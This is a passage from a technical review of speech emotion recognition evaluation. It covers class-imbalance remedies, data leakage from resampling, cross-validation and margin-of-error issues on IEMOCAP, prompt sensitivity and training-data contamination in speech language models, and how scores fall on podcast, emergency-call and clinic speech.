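Tzeng and colleagues conclude that focal loss preserves accuracy on common emotions while significantly improving recognition of rare ones. The table doesn't support the claim about rare emotions. Focal loss classified over 10% more of the utterances correctly than weighted loss, but macro-F1, which weights every emotion equally, was the same. The extra correct answers were probably mostly for common emotions, and any gain in F1 on those emotions must have been offset by a loss on others. The comparison also doesn't include a system trained with ordinary loss, so it can't show how much any of the remedies helped.

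The results of Uniyal and Abrol are also hard to interpret. In one version of their system, focal loss raised accuracy on the development data from 58.6% to 63.7% and F1 from 54.2% to 62.8%. However, the recall they report is identical to the accuracy in both cases. Recall always equals accuracy when it is averaged across classes in proportion to their size, so the F1 is probably weighted the same way. If so, the improvement could have come entirely from neutral and happy speech.

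Researchers often combine the methods. *1st Place Solution to Odyssey Emotion Recognition Challenge Task1* (2024) multiplies focal loss, with γ set to 2 or 2.5, by class weights and combines seven models. *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Multimodal Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) uses a γ of 3 and reports lower performance on both of its datasets when γ is 0, which turns focal loss into ordinary cross-entropy.

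Ueda and colleagues found that the best remedy for uneven class sizes depends on the class mix of the test. They built six pairs of systems with weighted loss. For one system in each pair, they also balanced neutral against emotional speech in every batch and added a second loss that separated the two. They then drew 100 samples from the development data, with equal numbers of each emotion, and averaged the F1 scores. These additions raised the score in four pairs and lowered it in two, by no more than about 2 points.

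They then trained another classifier to combine the outputs of all 12 systems. Fear was the rarest emotion, with 1,120 utterances, so they used that many of each emotion, for a total of 8,960 of the 66,992 available (13%). Compared with the system that had done best on the balanced samples, the combined classifier raised F1 on those samples from 41.7% to 43.0%. On the development data with their original mix of emotions, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.8% and macro-F1 from 38.8% to 37.9%. This trade made sense for a competition whose test set had 400 utterances of each emotion, but it would make less sense if the goal were overall accuracy in a service whose users mostly speak neutrally.

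### Resampling before splitting

Repeating utterances to balance the classes can invalidate a test if researchers do it before they split the data. The happy-only version of IEMOCAP has 595 happy and 1,708 neutral utterances, so including each happy utterance three times (1,785 in total) makes the two classes about equal. If a researcher then puts a random 80% of the files into training, the system will have trained on an exact copy of about 96% of the happy test files (1 − 0.2 × 0.2).

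This is the same leak as making altered copies before the split, but it affects only the emotions that the researcher repeated. Recall for those emotions rises because the system has memorised the answers, so balancing appears to have solved the problem of rare emotions. A system could score close to 100% on happy speech without having learned anything general about it.

Splitting by session prevents the leak, but the test set still has an artificial class mix, as it does when a researcher removes neutral utterances to even out the classes. This has little effect on recall, because each emotion's recall is calculated only from utterances of that emotion, but it changes precision and WA. Suppose a system recognises 60% of happy utterances and wrongly labels 10% of neutral ones "happy". With 100 happy and 900 neutral test utterances, it uses the label correctly 60 times and wrongly 90 times,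 so its precision is 40%. If the researcher removes 800 of the neutral utterances, the system uses the label wrongly only 10 times and its precision rises to 86%.

To avoid both problems, researchers should split the data first and then resample only the training part of each fold. The validation and test parts should keep their original mix of emotions, unless researchers also want to report results for a balanced mix.

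### Combining folds when an emotion is rare

Averaging the fold scores and pooling the test answers usually give a similar WA on IEMOCAP, because the sessions are similar in size. The difference can be large for a rare emotion, especially with F1. Here is an invented example with two folds:

| | Utterances of the emotion | Correct | Missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0% |
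| Fold 2 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 66.7% |
| Pooled | 20 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 61.5% |

The average of the two folds is 33.3%, little more than half of the pooled figure. The two utterances the system missed in fold 1 count as much as the 18 in fold 2. If a fold has no utterances of an emotion, recall for that emotion is undefined, and the researcher has to leave the fold out or invent a value. Disgust has only two turns in IEMOCAP, so this would happen in most folds.

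Pooling results across folds gives a more stable score for rare emotions, while separate fold scores show how much results vary between speakers. Readers can calculate both if a paper prints the confusion matrix for each fold.

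## How well do current systems score, and can the scores be compared?

The best audio-only systems of 2025 and 2026 label about 78% of IEMOCAP's four-class subset correctly when tested on new speakers, and systems that also use transcripts do about as well. One fine-tuned speech language model reached 82%, but its developers haven't disclosed its training data. Many of the differences between papers are only a point or two, too small to show which system is better.

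### The highest scores

Two of the highest audio-only scores come from *Multi-Loss Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition with Energy-Adaptive Mixup and Frame-Level Attention* (2025) and *An Efficient Transfer Learning Method Based on Adapter with Local Attributes* (Song, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2025). Zhang and colleagues got the 82% by fine-tuning the speech language model Qwen2-Audio for the *VoxEmo* benchmark. The last row shows a more typical recent result. All four tests used five folds, with one session held out in each.

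| Audio-only system | WA | UA |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, Zhang and colleagues | 82.13% | 82.65% |
| *Multi-Loss Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition with Energy-Adaptive Mixup and Frame-Level Attention* | 78.47% | 79.14% |
| Song and colleagues | 77.56% | 78.32% |
| *From Generative to Discriminative* | 72.35% | 73.14% |

The systems in the next table also use text. Shi, Mi and colleagues combined two speech encoders with a text model in *Advancing Emotion Recognition via Ensemble Learning*, a 2025 conference paper. These tests also held out one session at a time.

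| System using speech and text | Transcripts | WA | UA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Automatic | Not reported | 79.89% |
| *From Generative to Discriminative* | Human, with the previous utterance | 78.34% | 79.83% |
| *From Generative to Discriminative* | Automatic, with the previous utterance | 76.80% | 77.50% |
| Lin and colleagues | Human | 75.3% | 76.6% |

Lin and colleagues also list a slightly higher result for a system called SDMMKD, with a weighted accuracy (WA) of 79.74% and an unweighted accuracy (UA) of 80.68%. Its developers used ten-fold cross-validation, which tends to raise scores slightly.

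Experiments that add text to a single system show a clear benefit. In *From Generative to Discriminative*, WA rose from 72.35% to 76.80% when the system also got automatic transcripts of the current and previous utterances. Shi and colleagues got a UA of 74.63% from their two speech encoders and 79.89% after adding the text model. Yet if Qwen2-Audio is excluded, the best UA with text in the two tables is 79.89%, only 0.75 points above the best audio-only UA of 79.14%. The leading audio-only systems must therefore owe their high scores to other advantages, such as a better encoder or a more favourable test procedure.

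Some of the benefit of text may come from the repeated scripts. The text model of Shi and colleagues had a UA of 72.01% on its own after training on the other sessions. In *From Generative to Discriminative*, the general language model Gemma3-27b scored only 53.81% UA when it read human transcripts without training on IEMOCAP. Memorised lines may not explain the whole gap, because training also teaches a model how IEMOCAP's raters tend to label utterances.

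Higher scores are easy to find, but they may come from a different kind of test. Xiao (2025) reports more than 87% accuracy on four classes for LPGNet, a system that combines several types of input, and describes it as speaker-independent. Here, "speaker-independent" means that the system doesn't use speaker embeddings, the numbers that identify who is talking. Such a system can still be tested on the same speakers it was trained on, so the label alone doesn't make the 87% comparable with the scores above.

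### Choosing the best version on the test session

Each pass through the training data changes a system slightly, so its test score goes up and down. If researchers check the test session after each pass and report the highest score, luck will tend to raise the reported score. Suppose 30 versions of a system would each label 70% of new speakers' utterances correctly, and their scores on one test session vary at random with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will be about 72% on average. The real effect is usually smaller because successive versions are similar, but it raises the score in every fold, so averaging the folds doesn't remove it.

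The same thing happens when researchers choose a system's settings by their test scores. Song and colleagues trained on four sessions and used the fifth as the validation set, with no separate test set. Their method sorts short pieces of speech into clusters, and they tried four numbers of clusters:

| Clusters | UA |
|---|---|
| 128 | 76.10% |
| 256 | 77.00% |
| 512 | 77.22% |
| 1,024 | 78.32% |

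The paper's headline result is the highest of the four. UA rose steadily with the number of clusters, so the improvement may be real, but only a test on a session that wasn't used to choose that number could confirm it. The paper also mentions fine-tuning on improvised dialogues with five classes, while its chart shows four emotions. If the test used only improvised speech, that would also help explain the high score.

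*Fusion or Confusion* (2025) shows how much such problems can raise scores when combined. It reran two published systems on CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech from 91 people. The original code chose which version to report by its test score and had the same speakers in training and test data. Correcting both problems lowered accuracy from 77.48% to 67.3% for one system and from 76.61% to 65.9% for the other. The researchers corrected both at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

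A rotating validation session, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, prevents this. Luck can still raise the validation score, but it doesn't inflate the test score, because the test session isn't used to make the choice. The drawback is that each classifier trains on six speakers instead of eight. *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* (2026) also reports the test score of the version with the best validation result.

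Even when the sessions are rotated, test data can influence the choice of settings. Each session is the validation set in one fold and the test set in another, so if researchers average the validation scores from all five folds and pick one setting for the whole study, every test session has influenced that setting. They can avoid this by choosing settings separately within each fold or fixing them before the experiment.

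### How large is the margin of error?

The margin of error depends on whether the sample is 5,531 utterances or five sessions. For a system with an accuracy of 70%, the 95% margins are:

- Utterances as the sample: 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 5,531) = 1.2 percentage points
- Sessions as the sample: 2.78 × 3 ÷ √5 = 3.7 percentage points

The second calculation assumes the five session scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five scores give only a rough estimate of how much scores vary between sessions.

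The smaller margin is misleading because it treats each utterance as independent evidence, when a system that misreads one actor's voice can make a hundred related mistakes. The larger margin is better for estimating how a system would do on other pairs of actors recorded in the same way.

A standard deviation of 3 points is realistic. In *From Generative to Discriminative*, the standard deviation of WA across sessions ranged from 1.8 to 4.0 points for the versions with the new classification layer. It was 3.66 points for the version with automatic transcripts and the previous utterance, which gives a WA of 76.8% plus or minus 4.5 points. *Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) reports that adding CREMA-D's 91 speakers to the training data made a system less sensitive to the voices in particular sessions but improved accuracy only modestly.

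Even 3.7 points may be too small, because the calculation treats the five scores as independent. When researchers train on all four remaining sessions, any two folds share three training sessions. *Fusion or Confusion* compares systems with a statistical model that accounts for this overlap.

Retraining the same system also changes the score. Lin and colleagues trained one version of their system three times with different random starting values and got an average UA of 73.0%. When they repeated the whole procedure, the average was 72.1%. A score from a single training run could be about a point higher or lower by chance.

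### Which improvements are larger than the margin?

The table compares some published gains with the 3.7-point margin.

| Change | Gain | Above 3.7 points? |
|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Loss Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition with Energy-Adaptive Mixup and Frame-Level Attention*, compared with an earlier system by Tang and colleagues | 6.8 points WA | Yes |
| Adding text to two speech encoders, Shi and colleagues | 5.3 points UA | Yes |
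| Adding automatic transcripts and the previous utterance, *From Generative to Discriminative* | 4.5 points WA | Yes |
| A different type of network and an extra output for valence and arousal, Lin and colleagues | 3.0 points UA | No |
| A classification layer instead of a written answer, speech only, *From Generative to Discriminative* | 2.5 points WA | No |
| Adding an audio-language model to a speech encoder, *Prompt Amplification and Zero-Shot Late Fusion in Audio-Language Models* | 2.0 points UA | No |
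| Song and colleagues, compared with the best earlier system in their table | 1.7 points WA | No |

A gain below 3.7 points can still be real. The margin applies to a single score, and much of it comes from some sessions being harder than others. Two systems tested on the same sessions face the same easy and hard speakers, so researchers can compare them session by session. Here is an invented example:

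| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Session 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 66% | 69% | 70% | 71% | 74% | 70% |
| System B | 68% | 70% | 72% | 74% | 76% | 72% |
| Difference | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Each system's score has a margin of almost 4 points, but the differences between the systems' scores are so consistent that their mean has a margin of only 0.9 points. System B is therefore probably better, although the gain is 2 points.

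Two of the smaller gains in the previous table have statistical support. Lin and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 1.0 to 4.7 points for their 3.0-point gain by repeatedly drawing five sessions at random, with repeats allowed. *From Generative to Discriminative* used a paired test and found that its classification layer gave a statistically significant improvement in macro-F1 when the system used speech alone.

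IEMOCAP has only five sessions, which limits what significance tests can show. If two systems were equally good, one of them would win all five sessions 6.25% of the time (2 × 0.5⁵). A two-sided test that only counts wins can therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold. Tests that use the size of the differences can, but they rely on assumptions that can't be verified with only five values. Lin and colleagues therefore treat results from one of their stricter tests as a sign of direction, not as independent proof.

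Most papers report only the average over folds, so readers can rarely make a paired comparison between papers. If every paper reported its five session scores, readers could make that comparison for any two systems tested on the same split.

### Nine systems under one protocol

In 2023, Antoniou and colleagues tried to rerun nine published systems with public code, using the ten folds they recommend. Six of the systems ran. The code by Feng and colleagues produced errors, and two systems by Xu and colleagues did not run or were no longer maintained.

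| System | Published WA | Published test | WA in the rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 78.15% | Ten folds | 78.15% |
| *Light-SERNet* | 70.23% | Ten folds | 71.43% |
| Wang and colleagues | 73.01% (HuBERT), 70.99% (wav2vec 2.0) | Ten folds | 69.61% |
| Zou and colleagues | 71.64% | Ten folds | 69.2% |
| Shor and Venugopalan | 73.2% | Session 5 only | 68.05% |
| Zhu and Li | 73.70% | Random split, happy turns left out | 63.82% |

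The rerun changed the ranking. *Light-SERNet* had the lowest published score of the six but came second, while the system by Zhu and Li fell from second to last. Shor and Venugopalan's system lost about 5 points when the test covered all ten speakers instead of the two in session 5, which suggests that a score from a single session can be misleading.

Antoniou and colleagues count the first five systems in the table as reproducible, although two of them scored 1.4 to 3.4 points less than published. Retraining a system from scratch could plausibly produce differences of this size. The system by Cai and colleagues came with trained weights, and its rerun score matches the published one to the second decimal, so the rerun probably used those weights. That would confirm how Cai and colleagues calculated the score, but not that retraining the system would reproduce it.

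These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that published results haven't risen steadily. Antoniou and colleagues also list a speaker-independent WA of 81.6% that Li, Zhao and Kawahara reported in 2019, which is higher than every recent score in the tables above except Qwen2-Audio's. The list shows no public code for the 2019 system, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

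### Has practice improved?

Researchers now have better tools for comparing systems. Ma and colleagues created EmoBox in 2024 because most datasets had no widely accepted split between training and test data, and repeating earlier experiments took a lot of work. EmoBox fixes the split for 32 datasets in 14 languages, so everyone who uses it on IEMOCAP tests on the same sessions and the same 5,531 utterances. Zhang and colleagues adopted this approach for *VoxEmo* and added a checklist of details that researchers should disclose.

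Scores can differ even when the encoder and split are the same. *From Generative to Discriminative* repeated the EmoBox experiment with Whisper-large and got a WA of 70.28%, 2.6 points below the 72.86% on the EmoBox leaderboard.

The leaderboard is also a poor guide to the best published results. According to *From Generative to Discriminative*, that Whisper result still ranked first in 2026, although several papers had reported scores more than 5 points higher.

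Some recent papers go further than a fixed split. Lin and colleagues list the test procedure, the inputs and both accuracy measures next to every earlier result they cite. They also repeat their training with different starting values and publish their code. They exclude from comparison any system whose developers didn't report whether the test speakers also appeared in the training data.

Other papers still have the old problems. Song and colleagues' 2025 paper had no separate test set. At least three of the five papers that Baah-Mensah and Owusu audited, including one from 2023, randomly split utterances from other acted collections. Practice has improved because researchers can now follow a shared protocol, but readers still have to check whether a particular paper did.

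### Speech language models depend on the prompt

When a speech language model has had no extra training, its score depends heavily on the prompt. The table gives the IEMOCAP results for the five prompts that Zhang and colleagues used.

| Prompt | Qwen2-Audio, WA | Audio Flamingo 3, WA |
|---|---|---|
| Name the emotion directly | 56.97% | 63.88% |
| Transcribe the words first | 46.90% | 48.88% |
| Describe the sound first | 59.09% | 61.40% |
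| Transcribe and describe | 43.85% | 42.07% |
| Transcribe, describe and explain | 44.90% | 45.99% |

Changing only the prompt shifted WA by 15 points for Qwen2-Audio and 22 for Audio Flamingo 3. These differences are several times the margin of error for a typical IEMOCAP score. The ranking of the models also depends on the prompt, since Qwen2-Audio did slightly better when asked for both a transcript and a description.

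No prompt was best for both models. Across the 35 datasets in *VoxEmo*, Audio Flamingo 3 usually did best when asked directly, while Qwen2-Audio most often did best when it described the sound first. Researchers therefore have to choose a prompt for each model, and choosing it by test score inflates the result, just as choosing the best training pass does. *Audio Flamingo 3* reports 63.8% for its own model and 59.2% for Qwen2-Audio, which are almost identical to each model's best score across the five prompts.

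*From Generative to Discriminative* gives results for newer models, also with speech alone and no extra training:

| Model | WA | UA |
|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 76.48% | 76.15% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 70.46% | 70.38% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 67.33% | 66.46% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 48.47% | 43.96% |
| Phi4-Multimodal | 47.30% | 48.44% |

Newer and larger models are not always better here. Qwen3-Omni-30B did worse than Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. Audio Flamingo 3 scored 12.6 points higher than its best score in *VoxEmo*. Differences in the prompts, or in how the model's written answers were turned into labels, could produce a gap this large.

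### Test data in a model's training data

Audio Flamingo 3 scored 76.48% without being fine-tuned for the test, but its original training data included IEMOCAP, so the score doesn't show how well it handles new speakers. Holding out a session doesn't make its speakers new to the model if the model has already trained on that session.

The size of the advantage from earlier training on IEMOCAP is unknown. Audio Flamingo 3 scored only 42% to 64% in *VoxEmo*, whereas a model that had memorised the labels would score close to 100%. Fine-tuning on IEMOCAP raised its WA only from 63.88% to 65.01%. The gain may be small because the model had already trained on the dataset, but fine-tuning also helped it less than it helped Qwen2-Audio on most other datasets.

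Qwen2-Audio's developers say they trained it on 370,000 hours of audio, but they haven't disclosed which recordings. This makes its score of 82.13% after fine-tuning hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues updated less than 0.15% of the model's parameters and still beat the EmoBox reference for IEMOCAP by 9 points.

This large gain may come from having plenty of training examples, since the fine-tuned model beat the EmoBox reference on 7 of the 11 datasets with at least 5,000 utterances and on none of the 9 with fewer than 1,000. The model can also use the meaning of the words, which helps on IEMOCAP. But if Qwen2-Audio's original training data included IEMOCAP, the model had already been trained on recordings of the test speakers. Only its developers can rule this out.

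## How far do scores fall on speech recorded outside the laboratory?

Scores are much lower on podcasts than on acted speech. The winner of a 2025 contest on podcast recordings had a macro-F1 of 43.2% for eight emotions, while another leading entry reached 79.9% on IEMOCAP with four emotions. The longer list of emotions explains part of the difference, but one speech language model scored 40 points lower on podcasts than on acted speech even when both tests used the same eight emotions.

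Few measurements of live use have been published, so nobody can use these figures to work out accuracy in a call centre or a clinic. Most of the evidence comes from two other kinds of test, which measure different things.

| Evidence | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Training on IEMOCAP and testing on another dataset | Whether what a system learned from IEMOCAP carries over to other recordings |
| Training and testing on naturalistic speech | How well current methods work when they have suitable training data |
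| Measurement in live use | How often a system is right for its actual users |

### From one dataset to another

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on each of four English datasets and tested every version on all four. IEMOCAP has the usual four emotions, and CREMA-D adds fear and disgust. MELD, which uses clips from the television series *Friends*, adds surprise to those six, and MSP-Podcast adds contempt. The prompt listed the emotions of the test dataset, whichever dataset the model had trained on. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

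| Fine-tuned on | Tested on CREMA-D (6) | IEMOCAP (4) | MELD (7) | MSP-Podcast (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | 91.1% | 79.9% | 30.7% | 25.8% |
| IEMOCAP | 76.8% | 82.4% | 24.7% | 31.5% |
| MELD | 86.6% | 81.6% | 39.3% | 34.1% |
| MSP-Podcast | 78.6% | 68.1% | 30.8% | 29.2% |
| Nothing (best prompt) | 69.4% | 59.4% | 28.1% | 20.4% |

The last row is calculated from the gains that Zhang and colleagues report over the best prompt.

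The version trained on IEMOCAP scored 82.4% on new IEMOCAP speakers and 31.5% on podcasts, a fall of 51 points. The version trained on podcasts did slightly worse on podcasts, at 29.2%, so the acted training data does not seem to explain the fall. In this experiment, the test set mattered far more than the training set. Even without fine-tuning, the model scored 39 points lower on podcasts than on IEMOCAP.

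Suitable training data probably matters more than the table suggests. Zhang and colleagues adjusted only a small part of the model and used the same settings for every dataset. Systems built for podcasts, described below, exceed 40% on other parts of MSP-Podcast.

The datasets also label different emotions, which affects the scores. An ordinary classifier trained on IEMOCAP can output only four emotions, so its F1 is zero for each of the other four in MSP-Podcast, and its macro-F1 there can't exceed 50%. On CREMA-D, which adds only fear and disgust, the limit would be 67%. Qwen2-Audio scored 76.8% on CREMA-D after fine-tuning on IEMOCAP, so it must have recognised some fear or disgust, although its fine-tuning covered neither. A speech language model can do this because it learned the words for other emotions before fine-tuning.

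When tested on IEMOCAP, the version trained on podcasts scored 68.1%, 14 points below the version trained on IEMOCAP. The version trained on *Friends* scored 81.6%, almost the same as the IEMOCAP version, although its fine-tuning data included none of the IEMOCAP actors or plays. The model may have learned something general about emotion in acted dialogue, or Qwen2-Audio's original training data, which is undisclosed, may have included IEMOCAP.

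Fine-tuning Audio Flamingo 3 on IEMOCAP, however, lowered its macro-F1 from about 30% to 20% on MELD and from about 29% to 19% on MSP-Podcast. Every version trained on one dataset and tested on MELD or MSP-Podcast did worse than the original model. Even training on MSP-Podcast lowered the score on MSP-Podcast, so the fine-tuning settings may not have suited this model, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a developer who adapts a general model to IEMOCAP can't assume it will improve on other speech.

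Few cross-dataset studies report each emotion separately. Bano and colleagues did, and their MELD-trained system almost completely failed to recognise fear. The test clips were not especially subtle, since the researchers had used emotion recognition software to remove most of the weakly emotional ones and then dropped any on which their annotators disagreed. They also point out that datasets made from television series often have the same characters in the training and test data. A score on MELD may therefore benefit from familiar voices, as a score on a random split of IEMOCAP can.

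### The podcast challenges

Researchers can avoid the mismatch between datasets by training and testing on naturalistic speech. The largest public comparison of this kind is the Interspeech 2025 challenge, which attracted 93 research teams. No speaker in the test set appeared in the training data. Naini, Goncalves and colleagues (2025) organised the challenge and describe the results in *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*.

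The recordings came from a release of MSP-Podcast with 324 hours of speech by 3,513 people, according to *EMO-Debias* (2025). The test had 3,200 clips, 400 for each of eight emotions. The organisers kept the correct answers secret and limited the number of submissions, so teams had little chance to choose settings based on their test scores.

*MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, a combination of 14 models, most of which use both sound and automatic transcripts. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues) describes a simpler system used by one of the top three teams. The table also includes results from a similar challenge in 2024, reported in *Odyssey 2024* (Goncalves, Salman and colleagues).

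| System | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner, Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues | Speech and text | 43.2% |
| 2025, three combined systems, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues | Speech and text | Above 41% |
| 2025, one WavLM system, Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues | Speech | Above 37% |
| 2024 winner | Speech and text | 35.7% |
| 2024 baseline | Speech | 31.1% |

The baseline is the system the organisers provided for comparison. In 2025 it must have scored below 36%, because Shi and colleagues came sixth and beat it by 7.4 points. Random guessing would get 12.5% of the answers right.

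The winning team, Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues, set aside a tenth of their data as an internal test set and reached a macro-F1 of 47.2% on balanced samples from it. Their score on the organisers' secret test set was 4 points lower. They had also used such balanced samples to choose between models, so luck could have raised the internal score.

The winning teams' overall scores don't show how well their systems recognised any particular emotion. Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues warn that good results on common emotions can account for much of a good macro-F1, and they measured the rarer emotions separately. When they trained a system to predict additional ratings, its macro-F1 on the development data rose from 40.6% to 41.1%, but its results for the rarer emotions got slightly worse.

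### Why 43% and 80% are not directly comparable

The gap between 80% and 43% doesn't measure the effect of natural speech alone, because the number of emotions also rises from four to eight. That change halves the accuracy of random guessing from 25% to 12.5%. The additional emotions are also hard to tell apart, since contempt can sound like disgust or anger.

The labels are also chosen differently. On IEMOCAP, an emotion needs at least two of three votes to become the label. At least five people rated each podcast clip, and the emotion with the most votes became the label, so two votes out of five can be enough if the other three votes go to three other emotions. A system can then be marked wrong for choosing an emotion that received nearly as many votes as the label.

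In some ways, the podcast test is easier than real podcasts. The organisers left out clips labelled "other" and clips on which the raters reached no agreement, which make up about 19% of the training data. But they also used equal numbers of each emotion, which makes accuracy look lower than it would on ordinary podcast speech, most of which is neutral. The three combined systems of Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues labelled 57.0% of the development clips correctly, although their macro-F1 there was 43.1%.

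Shi and colleagues tested the same models on both datasets, so the choice of model does not explain the difference in scores between them. They used the challenge's development data as the podcast test. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

| Model | IEMOCAP, four emotions | MSP-Podcast, eight emotions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM, speech | 70.4% | 32.1% | 38.3 points |
| Whisper, speech | 71.9% | 34.2% | 37.8 points |
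| RoBERTa, text | 71.8% | 31.8% | 40.0 points |
| Full system, speech and text | 79.9% | 41.5% | 38.3 points |

The number of emotions still differs, but we can correct for guessing. The full system's average recall was 79.9% on IEMOCAP, where guessing gives 25%, and 48.6% on podcasts, where guessing gives 12.5%. It therefore covered 73% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score on IEMOCAP, and 41% on podcasts. The correction narrows the gap from 38 points of macro-F1 to 32 points on this scale, but it doesn't account for some of the added emotions being especially easy to confuse.

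The text model's score fell as far as the speech models' scores. Poor sound can cause errors in automatic transcripts, but it seems unlikely to lower a text model's score by 40 points. Background noise and cheap microphones are therefore probably not the main reason for the low podcast scores. The text model may also have benefited from IEMOCAP's repeated scripts, which podcasts don't have.

### The same eight emotions, acted and spontaneous

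VoxEmo gives a closer comparison because it tests the same model on two English datasets with the same eight emotions: MEAD, which contains speech acted by 60 people, and MSP-Podcast. After fine-tuning on each dataset, Qwen2-Audio had a macro-F1 of 69.6% on MEAD and 29.2% on the first MSP-Podcast test set. The podcast score was 40 points lower even though MSP-Podcast had far more speech to train on, with about 213,000 utterances compared with 32,000 in MEAD.

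The 40-point difference may not come from spontaneous emotion alone. The actors in MEAD read set lines, and the correct answer is the emotion they intended to express. In MSP-Podcast, people say whatever they like, and the correct answer depends on listeners' votes. The podcast test set also has a much less even mix of emotions. Acting, fixed sentences and clear labels usually occur together in a dataset, so a comparison like this can't separate their effects.

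Averages over many datasets point the same way. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-Audio had a mean macro-F1 of 66.0% on VoxEmo's acted datasets and 40.1% on those that Zhang and colleagues class as "in the wild". There are 28 acted datasets and seven others, and the scores vary widely within each group:

| Dataset | Type | Emotions | Macro-F1 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoV-DB, English | Acted | 5 | 99.9% |
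| MEAD, English | Acted | 8 | 69.6% |
| EMOVO, Italian | Acted | 7 | 30.5% |
| EMNS, English | Acted | 8 | 11.1% |
| EmotionTalk, Mandarin | Talk show | 7 | 60.2% |
| BIIC-Podcast, Taiwanese Mandarin | Podcasts | 8 | 41.0% |
| MELD, English | Television series | 7 | 39.3% |
| MSP-Podcast, English, first test set | Podcasts | 8 | 29.2% |

Some very small datasets in the acted group, such as EMOVO with only 588 utterances, pull its average down. The group also includes datasets with one or two speakers, which would normally push the average up because the training and test data have to share voices. The "in the wild" group is mixed as well, since it includes MELD, in which professional actors speak scripted lines. The 26-point difference between the averages is good evidence that the naturalistic datasets are harder overall, but it can't be used to predict how far a particular system's score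 will fall.

### Emergency calls and clinic visits

In live use, unlike in podcasts, speakers are trying to get something done, often over a phone line, and are not talking for an audience. Many researchers have such uses in mind but test on other kinds of speech. The survey by Wong and colleagues lists papers that give call screening as a reason for the research. One from 2009 tested only on the acted sentences of EMO-DB. A 2019 paper that also mentioned health care and lie detection used IEMOCAP and an acted Mandarin collection. Others collected their own recordings.

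The published work closest to a live test uses stored recordings of real conversations. *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition* (2021) compares the improvised part of IEMOCAP with CEMO, a collection of calls to a French emergency centre. The researchers selected speech with four emotions from each.

| | IEMOCAP, improvised | CEMO, callers only |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 10 | 807 |
| Segments | 2,280 | 6,931 |
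| Segments per speaker | More than 200 on average | 46 at most |
| Speakers who expressed all four emotions | 100% | 4% |
| Women | 50% | 65% |

Only 22% of the callers' segments were emotional, so a system in an emergency centre would process mostly neutral speech. Each caller's voice would be new, and the system would have little time to adapt to it. It could rarely compare a caller's angry voice with the same caller's happy or sad voice, whereas it can do this with the IEMOCAP actors.

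The callers are also more varied. *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023) describes patients, relatives, neighbours and strangers of different ages, with regional and foreign accents. Alcohol, medication or a cold had changed some of their voices. IEMOCAP has no comparable speakers, so a score on it doesn't measure how well a system would recognise these callers' emotions.

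Even tests on real calls can differ greatly from live conditions. *Exploring Attention Mechanisms for Multimodal Emotion Recognition* (2023) uses 4,224 CEMO segments, with 1,056 each for anger, fear, neutral and positive speech. The researchers removed many of the neutral and fearful segments and kept only those on which the annotators agreed. Callers provided too few angry segments, so the researchers added some from the centre's staff. The resulting dataset is useful for comparing methods, but accuracy on it would differ from accuracy in use at the emergency centre.

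The anger in these calls also differs from anger in IEMOCAP. More than 85% of the patients' anger was annoyance or impatience. The nearest IEMOCAP label may be "frustrated", which the four-class subset leaves out, so a system trained on that subset would get few examples of this kind of anger.

In a small test, Yeung and colleagues ran emotion recognition systems on Mandarin recordings from spine clinics. They expected this speech to be harder to classify than laboratory speech because patients' emotions are subtle, hospitals are noisy and most of the conversation is neutral and practical. Two of the systems had an average recall of 24.6%, not far above the 16.7% that guessing would give for six emotions.

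The overall accuracy of 61.5% comes from only 65 utterances, so its 95% margin of error is about 12 points, even if every utterance counts as independent evidence. The result is therefore a reason for caution about these systems, but it is not a precise estimate of how they perform in clinics. The study also used recordings that the researchers had already collected and labelled, whereas a real service would have to find the patient's speech by itself and respond to all of it.

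Live measurements are scarce partly because they require correct answers to compare the system's output with. Several people have to listen to each private conversation and label it, to show how far they agree. Companies that run live emotion recognition services may have done this without publishing the results.

### Noise, phone lines, accents and languages

It would be useful to know how many points each difference costs, but the comparisons above change many things at once. None of them isolates the effect of a phone codec, automatic segmentation, accent or age. There are good reasons to expect each to matter:

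- Phone codecs compress speech and can remove high frequencies, which contain some of the information about voice quality.
- Automatic segmentation can cut a sentence in half or put two people in one segment, which IEMOCAP's manual division into turns largely avoids.
- An accent or an older voice can have habits of pitch and rhythm that a system mistakes for emotion.

Most of the evidence on background noise is about ways to reduce its effect. One abstract in the US National Science Foundation's public repository describes a system that learns to clean up speech and recognise emotion at the same time. When the noise was as loud as the speech, its macro-F1 was 3.7% better than the original system's. This shows that some of the loss from noise can be recovered, but the abstract doesn't report how much the noise had lowered the score.

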